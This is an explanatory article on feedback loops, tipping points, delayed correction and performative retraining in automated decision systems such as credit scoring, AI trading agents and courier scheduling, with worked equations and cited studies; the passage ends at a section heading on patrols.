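# Feedback loops and tipping points in risks from AI-driven automated decisions

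## Feedback, delay and thresholds in automated decisions

An automated decision system is software that chooses and carries out actions (trades, loans, payments, police patrols) with little or no human review of each one. When many such systems run at once, their decisions change the conditions that they and other systems respond to next. For example, when a trading program sells, it pushes down the price that other trading programs use. These effects are usually minor. Under some conditions, though, the systems' responses amplify a small disturbance until the loss is many times what the disturbance alone would have caused, and sometimes the damage remains after the cause has gone. Economists, ecologists, engineers and AI safety researchers have all studied this problem, using mostly terms that are older than AI.

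### A lender that cuts credit limits

A credit card company might use software that cuts customers' credit limits when defaults rise. From the company's side, this is ordinary caution. But some customers were counting on that credit to get through a bad month, and without it a few of them default. The software counts these defaults along with the rest and cuts limits again.

Suppose that every 100 extra defaults lead, through the cuts, to 50 more in the next round. Those 50 lead to another 25, and so on, so the total approaches 200, twice what the company would have had without the cuts. The ratio of 0.5 is the *loop gain*, the size of the change in the next round caused by one unit of change in the current round.

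For a gain g, the total is 1 + g + g² + g³ and so on. Call it S. Everything after the first term equals g times S, so S = 1 + gS, which rearranges to

S = 1/(1 − g).

The formula holds only while g is below 1. At a gain of 1.1, it gives −10 defaults, which is impossible. Each round is a tenth larger than the one before, so the series has no finite sum. The total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it, such as the company running out of credit to withdraw or a manager turning off the software.

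| Loop gain | Total after 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 8.9 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 21 | 51 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 7.7 | 64 | 1,281 | no limit |

After five rounds, gains of 0.9 and 1.1 produce totals of 4.7 and 7.7, and an observer with noisy data could easily mistake one gain for the other. Small changes in the gain have a much larger effect when it is close to 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 lifts the final total from 2 to about 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, derives the same kind of multiplier outside lending, for investors whose software sells when prices fall.

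There is good evidence for half of the hypothetical lender's feedback loop. US card companies cut credit limits more often during the Great Recession and again at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. The CFPB's *New report explores the impact of credit card line decreases on consumers* puts the median cut at about 75%, and about 67% of the people who lost credit showed no sign of a recent missed card payment. A lender's own problems can also trigger cuts. Chava, Ganduri and colleagues (2023), in *Shocked by Bank Funding Shocks*, show that US banks passed their funding troubles on to cardholders by lowering limits.

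The evidence for the other half of the loop, from cuts to defaults, is weaker. The closest causal evidence concerns minimum payments. In *Liquidity Constraints and Credit Card Delinquency*, D'Astous and Shore (2015) studied a North American lender that raised the required monthly payment from 3% to 5% of the balance. Customers who were up to date mostly paid the extra, but those already behind found it harder to catch up, and the number of accounts going into default or bankruptcy rose by a modest 4.33%. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, by Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, reports a nationwide randomised trial of a Mexican credit card in which new borrowers' defaults barely responded to large interest cuts. A real lender's gain could therefore be well below 0.5, and the numbers used here to define terms are not estimates.

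### Responses that push back, and responses that come late

The lender's loop is a case of *reinforcing feedback*, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. (Technical writing often calls this "positive feedback", but "positive" here doesn't mean beneficial.) In *balancing feedback*, a change causes a response that pushes back against it. Suppose the company instead offers payment holidays when defaults rise, and each extra default triggers enough help to prevent half a default in the next round. The gain is now −0.5, and 1/(1 − g) is two thirds, so the company ends up with two thirds of the extra defaults that the disturbance caused.

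Something like this may already happen with credit cards. *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2026) found that increases in US card limits are more than five times as common as cuts, and that banks, which use algorithms to pick the accounts, initiate 80% of the increases. Extra credit can carry a household through unemployment, but it can also tempt people into debt. Borrowers use about a third of a bank-initiated increase to carry interest-bearing balances, so it isn't clear whether the loop is balancing or reinforcing in the long run.

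*Delay*, the time between a change and the response to it, can make an otherwise effective correction fail. Suppose monthly defaults are 100 above normal and would stay there if nobody acted. The company's relief programme overcorrects slightly, removing 110 defaults for every 100 above normal and tightening by the same proportion when defaults fall below normal. If the programme uses this month's figures, the excess goes from 100 to −10 to 1 and is almost gone. If it applies the same correction using last month's figures, the excess runs 100, 100, −10, −120, −109, 23, 143, and the swings keep widening.

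Delays in lending can be much longer than a month. At the bank d'Astous and Shore studied, an account counted as in default once it was six billing cycles behind. Software that revised credit limits every month could make six rounds of cuts before the defaults from the first round showed up.

### Thresholds, tipping points and the way back

So far the gain has been a fixed number, but in many systems it depends on how bad things already are. A customer who loses a card can often borrow elsewhere when few people are defaulting, but when many are, other lenders are lending less too, so each cut in credit does more harm.

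In this example with invented figures, let x be this year's default rate, in percent. Below 4%, next year's rate is 1 + 0.5x, so the gain is 0.5. Between 4% and 6%, it is 2x − 5, a gain of 2. Above 6%, it is 4 + 0.5x, and the gain is 0.5 again because the most fragile customers have already defaulted. A rate of exactly 2%, 5% or 8% stays the same from year to year. If a bad year lifts the rate from 2% to 4.5%, it then falls to 4%, 3%, 2.5% and slowly back to 2%. If a slightly worse year lifts it to 5.5%, it then rises to 6%, 7%, 7.5% and levels off at 8%.

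A *threshold* is a level at which a system's behaviour changes. The threshold at 5% is a *tipping point*, a threshold past which the system moves by its own dynamics to a different lasting state. The CORE Econ textbook chapter *A model of environmental collapse* treats Arctic sea ice the same way, with one stable state of extensive summer ice, another of very little, and a tipping point in between. It also distinguishes shocks, which move the system along a fixed curve, from shifts, which move the curve itself.

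The default rates above were responses to shocks. For a shift, suppose a recession adds u percentage points to next year's rate, whatever this year's rate is. The good state moves up from 2% to 2 + 2u (the old multiplier of 2 again) and the tipping point moves down from 5% to 5 − u. At u = 1 they meet at 4%. If u rises any higher, the good state no longer exists, and the rate climbs past 10% without any further bad luck. When the recession ends and u returns to zero, the rate falls only to 8%. To get back to 2%, conditions have to become more than one point better than they were at the start. This is *hysteresis*, in which undoing the cause does not undo the change because the way back has a different threshold. Global Tipping Points' *Appendix 1 glossary* (2023) defines the term in much the same way for the climate.

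Sources define "tipping point" differently. CORE Econ defines it as a level of the system itself (5% in the lender's case), while the formal definition in the review *Tipping points and cascading transitions* uses a critical value of an outside condition (u = 1). Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) also allows for gradual or reversible tipping points. A stricter definition that excludes these is more useful for judging harm because it distinguishes temporary from lasting losses.

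Not every reinforcing loop has a tipping point. *Abrupt Climate Change in an Oscillating World* explains that positive feedback makes a system sensitive, but that alternative stable states can exist only if the feedback is very strong. If the lender's middle gain were 0.9 instead of 2, the system would have only one resting state and could not get stuck. In systems with a smoother curve, the gain around the good state gradually rises towards 1 as conditions worsen, and recovery from small shocks takes longer. Researchers call this slower recovery *critical slowing down*, and some early-warning indicators depend on it.

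### Fading, runaway, lasting, or merely simultaneous

People use "feedback loop" and "tipping point" for all sorts of sudden losses. At least four different things go by these names.

At a gain of 0.5, the lender faces amplification that fades. The loss is larger than the original disturbance, perhaps much larger, but it has a ceiling and stops without intervention. In runaway growth (a gain above 1), each round exceeds the last until something outside the system stops it or the system runs out of material. Neither pattern implies lasting change, since even a runaway episode can end with things roughly where they were.

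The lender stuck at 8% after the recession has ended is an example of a lasting change of state. Such a change can be slow and undramatic. A flash crash, a steep price fall that largely reverses within minutes or hours, is nearly the opposite. The 2010 flash crash temporarily wiped roughly $1 trillion off US shares. Anyone who sold at the bottom lost money for good, but the market did not settle into a new state.

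A synchronised response, in which many systems act alike on a shared model, rule or input, can cause large harm without any feedback. Suppose ten lenders buy the same scoring model, an update contains an error, and on the same morning all ten cut the limits of the same kind of customer. The harm is large even though the loop gain is zero, since no lender reacted to another or to any consequence of the cuts. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that trading programs with similar strategies and a common signal can destabilise a market simply by selling at the same time.

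In practice, a synchronised response often starts a feedback loop, which makes the two hard to tell apart afterwards. Distinguishing them is still useful because the remedies differ. In Kohli's wealth-management model, spreading clients across more AI providers did not reduce market-wide selling, though it did limit the damage that one compromised provider could do. Making the automated selling rules less uniform and slower to execute, together with capping their trading, cut the worst of the selling by 63%. The investors were simulated, but the same reasoning applies outside the model. Using more diverse models reduces shared errors but does little about a loop that runs through prices.

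### What automation changes

Feedback loops such as bank runs and market panics existed long before computers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, say that what is new about AI agents is their potential to create fast, large-scale feedback loops outside high-frequency trading. Their example is a market for insurance or household energy in which many customers leave the shopping to a language-model agent, a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out actions. One seller cuts its price slightly and many agents switch to it. Overwhelmed by demand, the seller raises its price, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which does the same. Most human customers would have stayed put out of inertia, which would have damped these swings.

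Shared models make simultaneous action more likely. Kohli cites September 2026 figures that put one provider's share of the world's chatbot use at 80.5%, and calculates that with such concentration, the views of millions of AI-advised investors would vary about as much as those of two independent people. The estimate depends on how strongly different companies' models agree, but on Kohli's assumptions even perfect diversity among providers would raise the number of independent people only from about two to 3.5. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish the failure of one model that everyone uses from the synchronised failure of several similar models, and both from the feedback loops that form once AI becomes part of a large platform.

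Timing matters as well as similarity. In the simulations of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a false-alarm style of shock is not even necessary to see why: 

the same 400 agents, given the same headline, crashed the market in every run when they shared a clock, and in only 13% of runs when each traded on its own cycle of one to ten minutes. With 600 agents, separate clocks hardly helped, and the market crashed in 97% of runs.

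Hammond and colleagues observe that competition pushes firms towards trading programs that act much faster than their overseers. People then have less time to react when something goes wrong, so human correction comes late, like the late correction in the relief programme, even if the humans are no slower than before. *Leverage Points* quotes the systems theorist Donella Meadows's remark that slowing a system down gives more leverage than wishing its delays away. Reid and colleagues recommend slowing down markets full of agents through compulsory delays between decision and action, and through circuit breakers, which pause activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a limit.

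A circuit breaker is an automated decision that provides balancing feedback. AI can also strengthen balancing feedback by shortening delays. For example, software that spots a struggling borrower in the first week and offers a payment plan reduces the delay that made the relief programme swing. Speed helps both reinforcing and balancing loops, so the danger arises when reinforcing loops are fast and the balancing loops around them are slow.

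### Kinds of evidence

Some kinds of evidence are more useful than others for judging whether any real system has a gain near 1. Mathematical models, like the lender's, show exactly what follows from a set of assumptions, including where the thresholds lie, but they cannot test whether those assumptions hold. Experiments with people can establish cause and effect for a single link, as the Mexican card trial did, but most loops have more than one link.

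Simulations with AI agents let researchers rerun the same crash hundreds of times while changing one thing, such as the timing. Their main weakness is how they model the market around the agents, especially how much selling it can absorb. According to Hammond and colleagues, research on destabilising dynamics as of early 2025 still dealt mainly with small, abstract games and simple AI systems.

Observed failures are evidence of what has actually happened, but they are few, and their causes stay in dispute for years. Later studies of the 2010 crash, for example, concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to it but did not cause it. Arguments about society as a whole deal with the largest possible losses, which cannot be tested by experiment, and they rely most heavily on analogy. They are useful for working out what conditions a lasting collapse would require, but much less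 useful for estimating how likely it is.

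## Mathematical models of amplified shocks, shared errors and late correction

The lender's loop gain was invented. For investors whose software sells when prices fall, Kohli derives the gain from quantities that a regulator could try to measure. Kohli also derives the share of the market beyond which each round of such selling would set off a larger one.

### The critical share of automated sellers

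A client has $100 and wants to keep at least $90. The software treats the $10 above that floor as a cushion and puts five times the cushion, $50, into shares. If share prices fall by 10%, the client loses $5, the cushion halves, and the target for shares drops to $25. The client's shares are now worth $45, so the software sells $20 worth.

Dividing that $20 by the client's $100 and by the 10% price fall gives 2. Kohli calls this number ε, the amount sold per dollar of wealth for each unit of price fall. It equals (m − 1)e, where m is the multiple of the cushion (5) and e is the fraction of wealth in shares (0.5). The formula subtracts 1 because the price fall had already shrunk the holding by $5 before the software sold anything. Without that subtraction, ε would be 2.5, which overstates the gain by a quarter.

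Now suppose that AI-advised clients own a fraction α of the market, and that a fraction π of their wealth follows this rule. After a price fall of Δp, they sell πεα × Δp of the market's total value. The effect on prices depends on λ, the strength of price impact, and D, the depth of the market: selling 1% of the market lowers prices by λ/D percent. Each fall is therefore the previous one multiplied by

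κ = πελα/D.

The loop gain is κ, so the total fall is the first fall multiplied by 1/(1 − κ). The gain reaches 1 at a critical share of α* = D/(πελ).

If half of the advised wealth follows the rule, πε is 1. If selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%, πελ/D is 5 and the critical share is 20%. At a share of 10%, the gain is 0.5 and the selling doubles any initial fall. At 16%, the selling multiplies the fall by 5, and at 19% by 20. Each client's software follows the same rule at 19% as at 10%, so inspecting one client's account would not reveal the difference.

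The multipliers hold only for small shocks. At a share of 19%, the formula turns a 2% fall into a 40% fall, but these clients don't own enough stock to cause that. Their holdings under the rule come to 4.75% of the market (19% × ½ × ½), and selling all of them would lower prices by about 24%. Even above the critical share, the selling stops when the sellers have nothing left to sell. The derivation also assumes that prices don't recover between rounds of selling.

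### When large sales move prices less

Kohli's threshold requires price impact to be proportional to sales, so that twice the selling causes twice the fall. For large orders, impact seems to grow more slowly than that. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, analysed the records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over almost eight years. On average, price impact grew with order size raised to the power 0.489, close to a square root, so an order four times as large moves the price only about twice as far.

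Let x be the total price fall and x₀ the initial one. With πε equal to 1, the clients sell αx of the market. If impact follows a square root with coefficient c, then

x = x₀ + c√(αx).

A square root grows more slowly than the number under it, so the left side always overtakes the right eventually as x increases. The equation therefore has a finite solution for every α, so there is no critical share. Setting c to 0.5 keeps the effect of selling 1% of the market at 5%, which makes the two kinds of market comparable. The table starts from a 2% fall and ignores the limit on what the clients own.

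| Share of the market (α) | Total fall, proportional impact | Total fall, square-root impact |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 5.8% |
| 16% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 19% | 40% | 8.3% |
| 20% | no limit | 8.5% |
| 40% | no limit | 13.7% |

At a share of 10%, the square-root market falls further, because the first sales move its price the most. Taken literally, the square root would turn even the tiniest shock into a 5% fall at a share of 20%, which isn't credible. Sato and Kanazawa expect impact to be roughly proportional to order size for small orders, so a realistic curve probably starts straight and bends later. In such a market, the gain could begin above 1 and drop below it as the selling grew, so the price would fall suddenly but only by a limited amount.

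The threshold may still exist, because the Tokyo result is about one investor splitting up one large order, whereas the loop involves many investors selling at once. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) tries to reconcile the square root for single orders with a relation between total order flow and prices that is roughly linear for small imbalances. *Universal scaling and nonlinearity of aggregate price impact in financial markets* (2017) cites earlier reports that the combined impact of many trades becomes linear, but finds an S-shaped curve after rescaling the data. An S-shaped curve would also limit the fall, but it would allow a larger fall than the square root if its straight part is long.

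The depth D may not stay constant either. Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2019), in *Endogenous Liquidity Crises*, use trading data to show that the supply of orders tends to shrink after large price swings. If buyers retreat during a fall, D drops and κ rises just when selling is heaviest. In one of Kohli's robustness checks, buyers retreated especially sharply, and one of three simulated markets collapsed despite the square-root impact. Whether a real market has a critical share therefore depends on whether the retreat of buyers outweighs the flattening of price impact.

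### Errors that do not average out

In Kohli's loop, the programs react to a price fall that has already happened, but they can also cause the first fall by making the same mistake at the same time. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, model a market of N agents and split each agent's action into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. It is convenient to call the remainder "error" because it is unrelated to the gap between price and value, though it can be a reasonable reaction to a news story.

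Suppose that each agent's error has variance σ² and that any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of all N² variances and covariances, divided by N². Of these terms, N are variances of size σ² and the other N(N − 1) are covariances of size ρσ². This gives

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term disappears as N grows, but ρσ² remains however many agents there are. Ross and colleagues call it a floor.

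To measure the floor, they gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's response that tracked the gap between price and value. A single model's errors had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010. Averaging a hundred models would reduce the variance to 0.00021 if their errors were independent, but with the measured correlation it would be 0.0101, nearly fifty times as much. Since the typical size of an error is the square root of its variance, averaging even an unlimited number of models would reduce the typical error by only about 31%.

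Using models from several companies lowers the floor on the error variance but doesn't remove it. Ross and colleagues divide the variance into a part shared within one family of models, a part shared by all agents, and a part unique to each agent. The part shared by all agents could come from reading the same news, or from agents that started with equal amounts of cash running out at the same moment. Suppose the family part is 30% of the total, the part shared by all agents is 20%, and the part unique to each agent is 50%. A market with one model family then has a floor at 50% of a single agent's variance. Three equally popular families lower it to 30% (a third of the family part, plus the 20% shared by all agents), and adding more families can't bring it below 20%.

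Kohli's estimate that millions of AI-advised investors would act like about two independent people comes from the same mathematics. The average view of n independent people has a variance of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the floor, ρσ², gives n = 1/ρ, so the estimate depends only on ρ, the average correlation between two investors' views.

Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in clients' views comes from their personal circumstances, which leaves a correlation of 0.6 between two clients of the same AI provider. For clients of different providers, the correlation is 0.6 × 0.48, or about 0.29. The 0.48 is based on the floor that Ross and colleagues measured. At September 2026 usage shares, two randomly chosen clients have a 66% chance of sharing a provider, so the average correlation is 0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.29, or about 0.49, and 1/0.49 is about 2.

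The 40% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If personal circumstances explained 20% of the variation, the layer of AI advice would act like 1.5 people, and at 80% it would act like 6. Market shares matter less, and the more even shares that Kohli uses for business customers give a figure of 2.7. Still, six independent opinions are very few among millions of clients, so the qualitative conclusion would hold even if the 40% were far off.

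A low number of independent views isn't harmful in itself. If the models share an accurate reading of the market, their agreement moves prices towards the right value faster, as in Ross and colleagues' simulations. But they point out that the price strays further than the floor implies if the agents' errors persist from one period to the next.

### Corrections that arrive late

The lender's relief programme became unstable when its figures were a month old. A simple equation shows how much delay a correction can tolerate. Imagine a delivery company whose software manages the number of couriers on duty. Every hour it calls in enough extra couriers to close 20% of the current shortage, or sends that proportion home if there is a surplus, but the changes take several hours to come into effect. If u is the shortage, k the strength of the correction and τ the delay, then

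du/dt = −k × u(t − τ).

The rate of change now depends on the shortage τ hours ago. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes the solutions when k is 1. Measuring time in units of 1/k extends this to any k, and the behaviour depends only on kτ. When kτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the shortage shrinks smoothly to zero. When kτ is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the shortage overshoots and oscillates, but the oscillations die out. When kτ is above π/2, the oscillations grow.

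The number π/2 comes from the borderline case, in which the swings neither shrink nor grow. Substituting u = cos(ωt) into the equation gives −ω sin(ωt) on the left and −k cos(ωt − ωτ) on the right. The two sides match if ω = k and ωτ = π/2, so kτ = π/2. The correction is then a quarter of a cycle late, so couriers are still arriving at the maximum rate when the shortage reaches zero.

For the delivery company, k is 0.2 per hour. With a delay of 5 hours, kτ is 1. Starting from a steady shortage of 100 couriers, the company reaches the right number after 5 hours, but more couriers keep arriving and it has 50 too many by hour 10. The swings then shrink to less than a quarter of their size with each cycle of about a day. With a delay of 8 hours, kτ is 1.6, just over the limit. The surplus peaks at 110 couriers in hour 13, more than the original shortage, and later swings grow by about 5% per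 cycle of 32 hours. The swings die out only if the delay is below 7.85 hours, and to avoid any overshoot the company would need a delay below 1.84 hours.

The software goes wrong because it ignores the couriers who are already on their way. People make a similar mistake in the beer game, a supply-chain exercise. The company could fix that, or it could correct more gently. At 10% per hour, a delay of 8 hours gives a kτ of 0.8 and the swings die out, but at 40% per hour, even a delay of 5 hours is too long. Automation that strengthens a response without shortening the delay can therefore destabilise a system that was working.

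In *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*, Bernard and Crauste (2014) prove that a system that is stable with a fixed delay is also stable when the delays vary around the same average. If some couriers took 4 hours to arrive and others 12, the company could be stable at an average of 8 hours even though it is unstable when every courier takes exactly 8. The condition kτ < π/2 is therefore a safe rule when only the average delay is known, but a system that breaks it may still be stable.

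### Two stable states and the way back

The lender's default rate had two resting states because its invented rule had sharp corners. Smooth feedback can produce the same thing. A standard example, which *Tipping points and cascading transitions* analyses as a special case, is

dx/dt = r + x − x³.

Here x is the condition of the system, with values near −1 meaning healthy and values near 1 meaning damaged, and r is the outside pressure on it. The term x is reinforcing feedback because it pushes the system further in whichever direction it has already gone. The term −x³ pushes back, and is stronger than x when x is above 1 or below −1.

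With no outside pressure, the system can rest at −1, 0 or 1. The state at 0 is unstable, so the system moves to 1 from slightly above it and to −1 from slightly below it. This middle state is the tipping point for x. As r rises, the healthy state and the tipping point move towards each other. They meet where the slope of x − x³ is zero, at x = −1/√3 (about −0.577) and r = 2√3/9 (about 0.385). Above this value of r, which mathematicians call a fold, the healthy state no longer exists. By symmetry, the damaged state disappears when r falls below about −0.385.

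| Outside pressure (r) | Resting state as r slowly rises | Resting state as r slowly falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.38 | −1.15 | 0.63 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

Suppose the pressure r rises to 0.39, stays there until the system has tipped, and then drops back to 0.38. The system was healthy at this pressure on the way up, but now it rests at 1.15. Removing the pressure altogether only brings it to 1. To restore the healthy state, r has to go below −0.385, which means improving conditions by twice the pressure the system could originally withstand.

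The equation also shows critical slowing down. Near the healthy state, small disturbances fade at a rate of 3x² − 1. This rate falls from 2 when r is zero to 0.19 when r is 0.38, so recovery takes about ten times as long.

### Tipping through noise or speed

A system can tip even when it is well away from the folds. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish tipping at a fold, tipping caused by random shocks and tipping caused by the speed of change, and note that these causes can combine.

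For random shocks, it helps to picture the system as a ball in a valley, with the damaged state in another valley across a hill. Small shocks jostle the ball, and eventually a run of them in the same direction carries it over. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the formula for the average wait. In one dimension it is

average wait ≈ 2π/√(ab) × e^(H/w),

where H is the height of the hill above the valley floor, w is the strength of the noise, and a and b measure how sharply the ground curves at the bottom of the valley and at the top of the hill. The formula is accurate when w is much smaller than H.

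For the fold equation with r = 0, H is 0.25, a is 2 and b is 1. Noise of strength 0.05 gives an average wait of about 660 time units. Halving the noise to 0.025 lengthens the wait to about 98,000. If r then rises to 0.2, roughly halfway to the fold, while the noise stays at 0.025, the hill gets lower and the average wait falls to about 150.

This sensitivity makes the formula hard to use for prediction. With noise of 0.025 and r at zero, overestimating the height of the hill by 20% makes the predicted wait more than seven times too long. The timing of any one event is also nearly unpredictable, because when the noise is weak, the chance of tipping in the next hour hardly depends on how long the system has been calm.

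Speed matters when a system has to keep up with changing conditions. The simplest example in Ashwin and colleagues is dx/dt = (x + p)² − μ, where p is an outside condition that rises at a constant speed v. Writing y for x + p turns this into

dy/dt = y² − μ + v.

With μ = 1 and p constant, the system has a stable state at y = −1 and a tipping point at y = 1 whatever the value of p, so every level of p is safe and there is no fold to cross. If p rises at a speed of 0.75, the stable state moves to −0.5 and the tipping point to 0.5, and the system lags behind p but still tracks it. Above a speed of 1, neither point exists and y grows without limit. A short burst of fast change can still be harmless. At a speed of 1.1, a system that starts at y = −1 takes about 8 time units to pass y = 1, and it recovers if p stops rising before then.

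A bank might face a similar problem if its staff could learn to supervise any one version of its trading software, but new versions arrived faster than they could learn them. Testing each version on its own would not reveal the problem. The exact critical speed of 1 comes from the simple equation, however. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), the critical speed can become a range in cyclical, chaotic or noisy systems, so that the same change sometimes causes tipping and sometimes doesn't.

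### Whether real systems are near a threshold

These models show that runaway selling and harmful corrections are possible, and they identify the quantities that determine the outcome, such as the share of wealth that follows a selling rule or the product of a correction's strength and its delay. They can't give the values of those quantities. A threshold at 20% of the market matters little in practice if the true share is 1% or if price impact flattens early.

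Estimates of how close markets are to a threshold disagree. A common method treats trading as a Hawkes process, in which every event, such as a price change, raises the chance of further events. The branching ratio is the average number of further events that each one triggers, and it plays the same role as the loop gain. One group of researchers estimated that markets had operated at a ratio of about 1 for decades. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) disputes this, tracing such estimates partly to biases caused by the fine structure of high-frequency data. No one has made a comparable measurement for AI-advised investors, because data on their combined trading don't yet exist at scale. In Kohli's simulations, the estimated gain reached only 0.06 even with proportional price impact and a 20% market share.

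A history of long calm and rare crashes doesn't show whether a market is close to a tipping point, because it is compatible with at least two models. In the order-book model of Fosset and colleagues, a liquidity crisis is certain once feedback exceeds a threshold and doesn't occur below it. If real markets work that way, they must either stay just under the threshold all the time or have feedback that varies and occasionally crosses it. Fosset and colleagues also describe a model in which feedback responds non-linearly to past price changes. In that model, occasional crises occur even when the market isn't near a tipping point.

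## Models of systems that learn from the effects of their own decisions

In the models above, every program followed a fixed rule. Many real systems change their rules because their owners regularly retrain them on recent data. Some of those data result from the system's own decisions. For example, a bank's software might rate a group of borrowers as risky, so the bank charges them more interest. The higher payments push some of them into default. When the bank retrains the software on these defaults, the software rates the group as even riskier.

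Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a mathematical framework for this loop in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. Credit scores and traffic forecasts are performative, unlike rain forecasts.

### When repeated retraining settles

Let θ be the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arises while that model is in use. Retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss, a measure of prediction error, on the current data. The company then deploys the new model, which changes the data again. Whether this cycle is guaranteed to settle depends on three quantities.

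The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models' parameters differ by 1, their data distributions differ by at most ε, measured as the average distance data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The *smoothness* β is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss changes when either the parameters or a data point moves by 1. The *strong convexity* γ is a minimum curvature of the loss, meaning that the slope rises by at least γ for each unit the parameters move.

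The argument is short for a model with a single parameter, θ. Changing the deployed θ by 1 moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ. The slope was zero at the old best value, so it is now at most εβ away from zero there. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of θ, the new best value lies within εβ/γ of the old one. The loop gain is therefore at most εβ/γ. When ε is below γ/β, the gain is below 1, and repeated retraining converges to a single *performatively stable* model, which retraining on its own data leaves unchanged.

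Suppose the bank predicts one number, the percentage of a group that will default, and uses the squared error as its loss. For this loss β equals γ, so the threshold is ε = 1. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, so retraining sets the prediction to the latest default rate. If 4% of the group would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds ε points to the actual rate, then

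next prediction = 4 + ε × current prediction.

With ε = 0.5, the predictions rise from 4% to 6%, 7% and 7.5%, and level off at 8%. With ε = 1.2, they rise from 4% to 8.8%, 14.6%, 21.5% and 29.8%, and keep rising faster until the bank stops lending to the group or almost everyone in it defaults.

When the gain is just below the threshold, retraining settles slowly, as the lender's loop did at a gain of 0.9. At a gain of 0.95, removing 99% of the initial error takes 90 rounds of retraining. A bank that retrains once a year could therefore mistake the slow climb for a trend among its borrowers.

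Retraining can fail above the threshold, but it doesn't always. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring using 18,357 real borrower records and made-up rules for how applicants adapt to the model. Retraining settled within a few rounds at low sensitivity and diverged at high sensitivity. A more gradual form of retraining also settled at low sensitivity, even though none of the values they tried met the theorem's condition for convergence. The conditions are therefore cautious, and a system that violates them may still be stable.

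A stable system can still be harmful. At 8%, the bank's prediction is exactly right, and however often the bank retrained its model, it would not discover that the default rate could have been half as high.

### Strong feedback and sharp cutoffs

The threshold applies to balancing feedback too. Suppose a navigation app predicts an 11-minute delay on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is bad. If each extra predicted minute cuts the actual delay by half a minute, retraining might produce forecasts of 11, 9.5 and 10.25, approaching 10. If it cuts the delay by 1.2 minutes, the forecasts would be 11, 8.8, 11.4 and 8.3, moving further from 10 each time.

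Cutoffs can prevent a model from becoming stable even when the average effect of predictions is small. Imagine a school that tutors every student whose predicted chance of graduating is 50% or less, and suppose that these students all graduate with tutoring and all fail without it. If the model predicts failure, the school tutors them and everyone graduates. The retrained model then predicts success, so the school stops tutoring and everyone fails. Perdomo and colleagues use the same mathematical example to show that a stable model may not exist. The data jump at the cutoff, so no finite ε can bound how much they change when the model changes.

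Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that schools and doctors often use cutoffs, and prove that predictions can still be stable if the institution chooses at random among several models. The school could switch randomly between predicting 50% and 51%. Half of the students would then get tutoring and graduate, so a prediction of about 50% would fit the pooled records as well as any other. The predictions would be stable, but half of the students would still miss out on tutoring that works.

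This approach can require many deployments, but a large platform may be able to launch only a few dozen models a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) presents a method that needs exponentially fewer deployments to reach high precision. The number of deployments still grows with the number of parameters, and the guarantee requires a convex loss, so it doesn't cover large neural networks.

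Penalising large predictions can also stabilise retraining. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes a penalty of strength δ that divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the bank's unstable rule becomes 2 + 0.6 × current prediction, which settles at 5%. However, a prediction of 5% leads to an actual default rate of 4 + 1.2 × 5 = 10%, so the stable model keeps predicting half the actual rate.

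Hardt argues that such a model can still be useful, because its predictions keep the right proportions if feedback is equally strong for everyone. If feedback is stronger for some groups than others, the model can even rank their risk in the wrong order. Suppose a second group has a 5% default rate whatever the bank predicts. The penalised model predicts 2.5% for this group and 5% for the first, although the second group would default more often if the bank charged everyone the lowest rate.

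Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from three successive models. For the bank with ε = 1.2, the first two changes in the prediction are 4.8 and 5.76 points, and the ratio 5.76/4.8 equals ε. The model's owner could detect dangerously strong feedback after two rounds of retraining, provided that nothing else changed between them. A recession, for example, would distort the estimate.

### Patrols that find crime where they look

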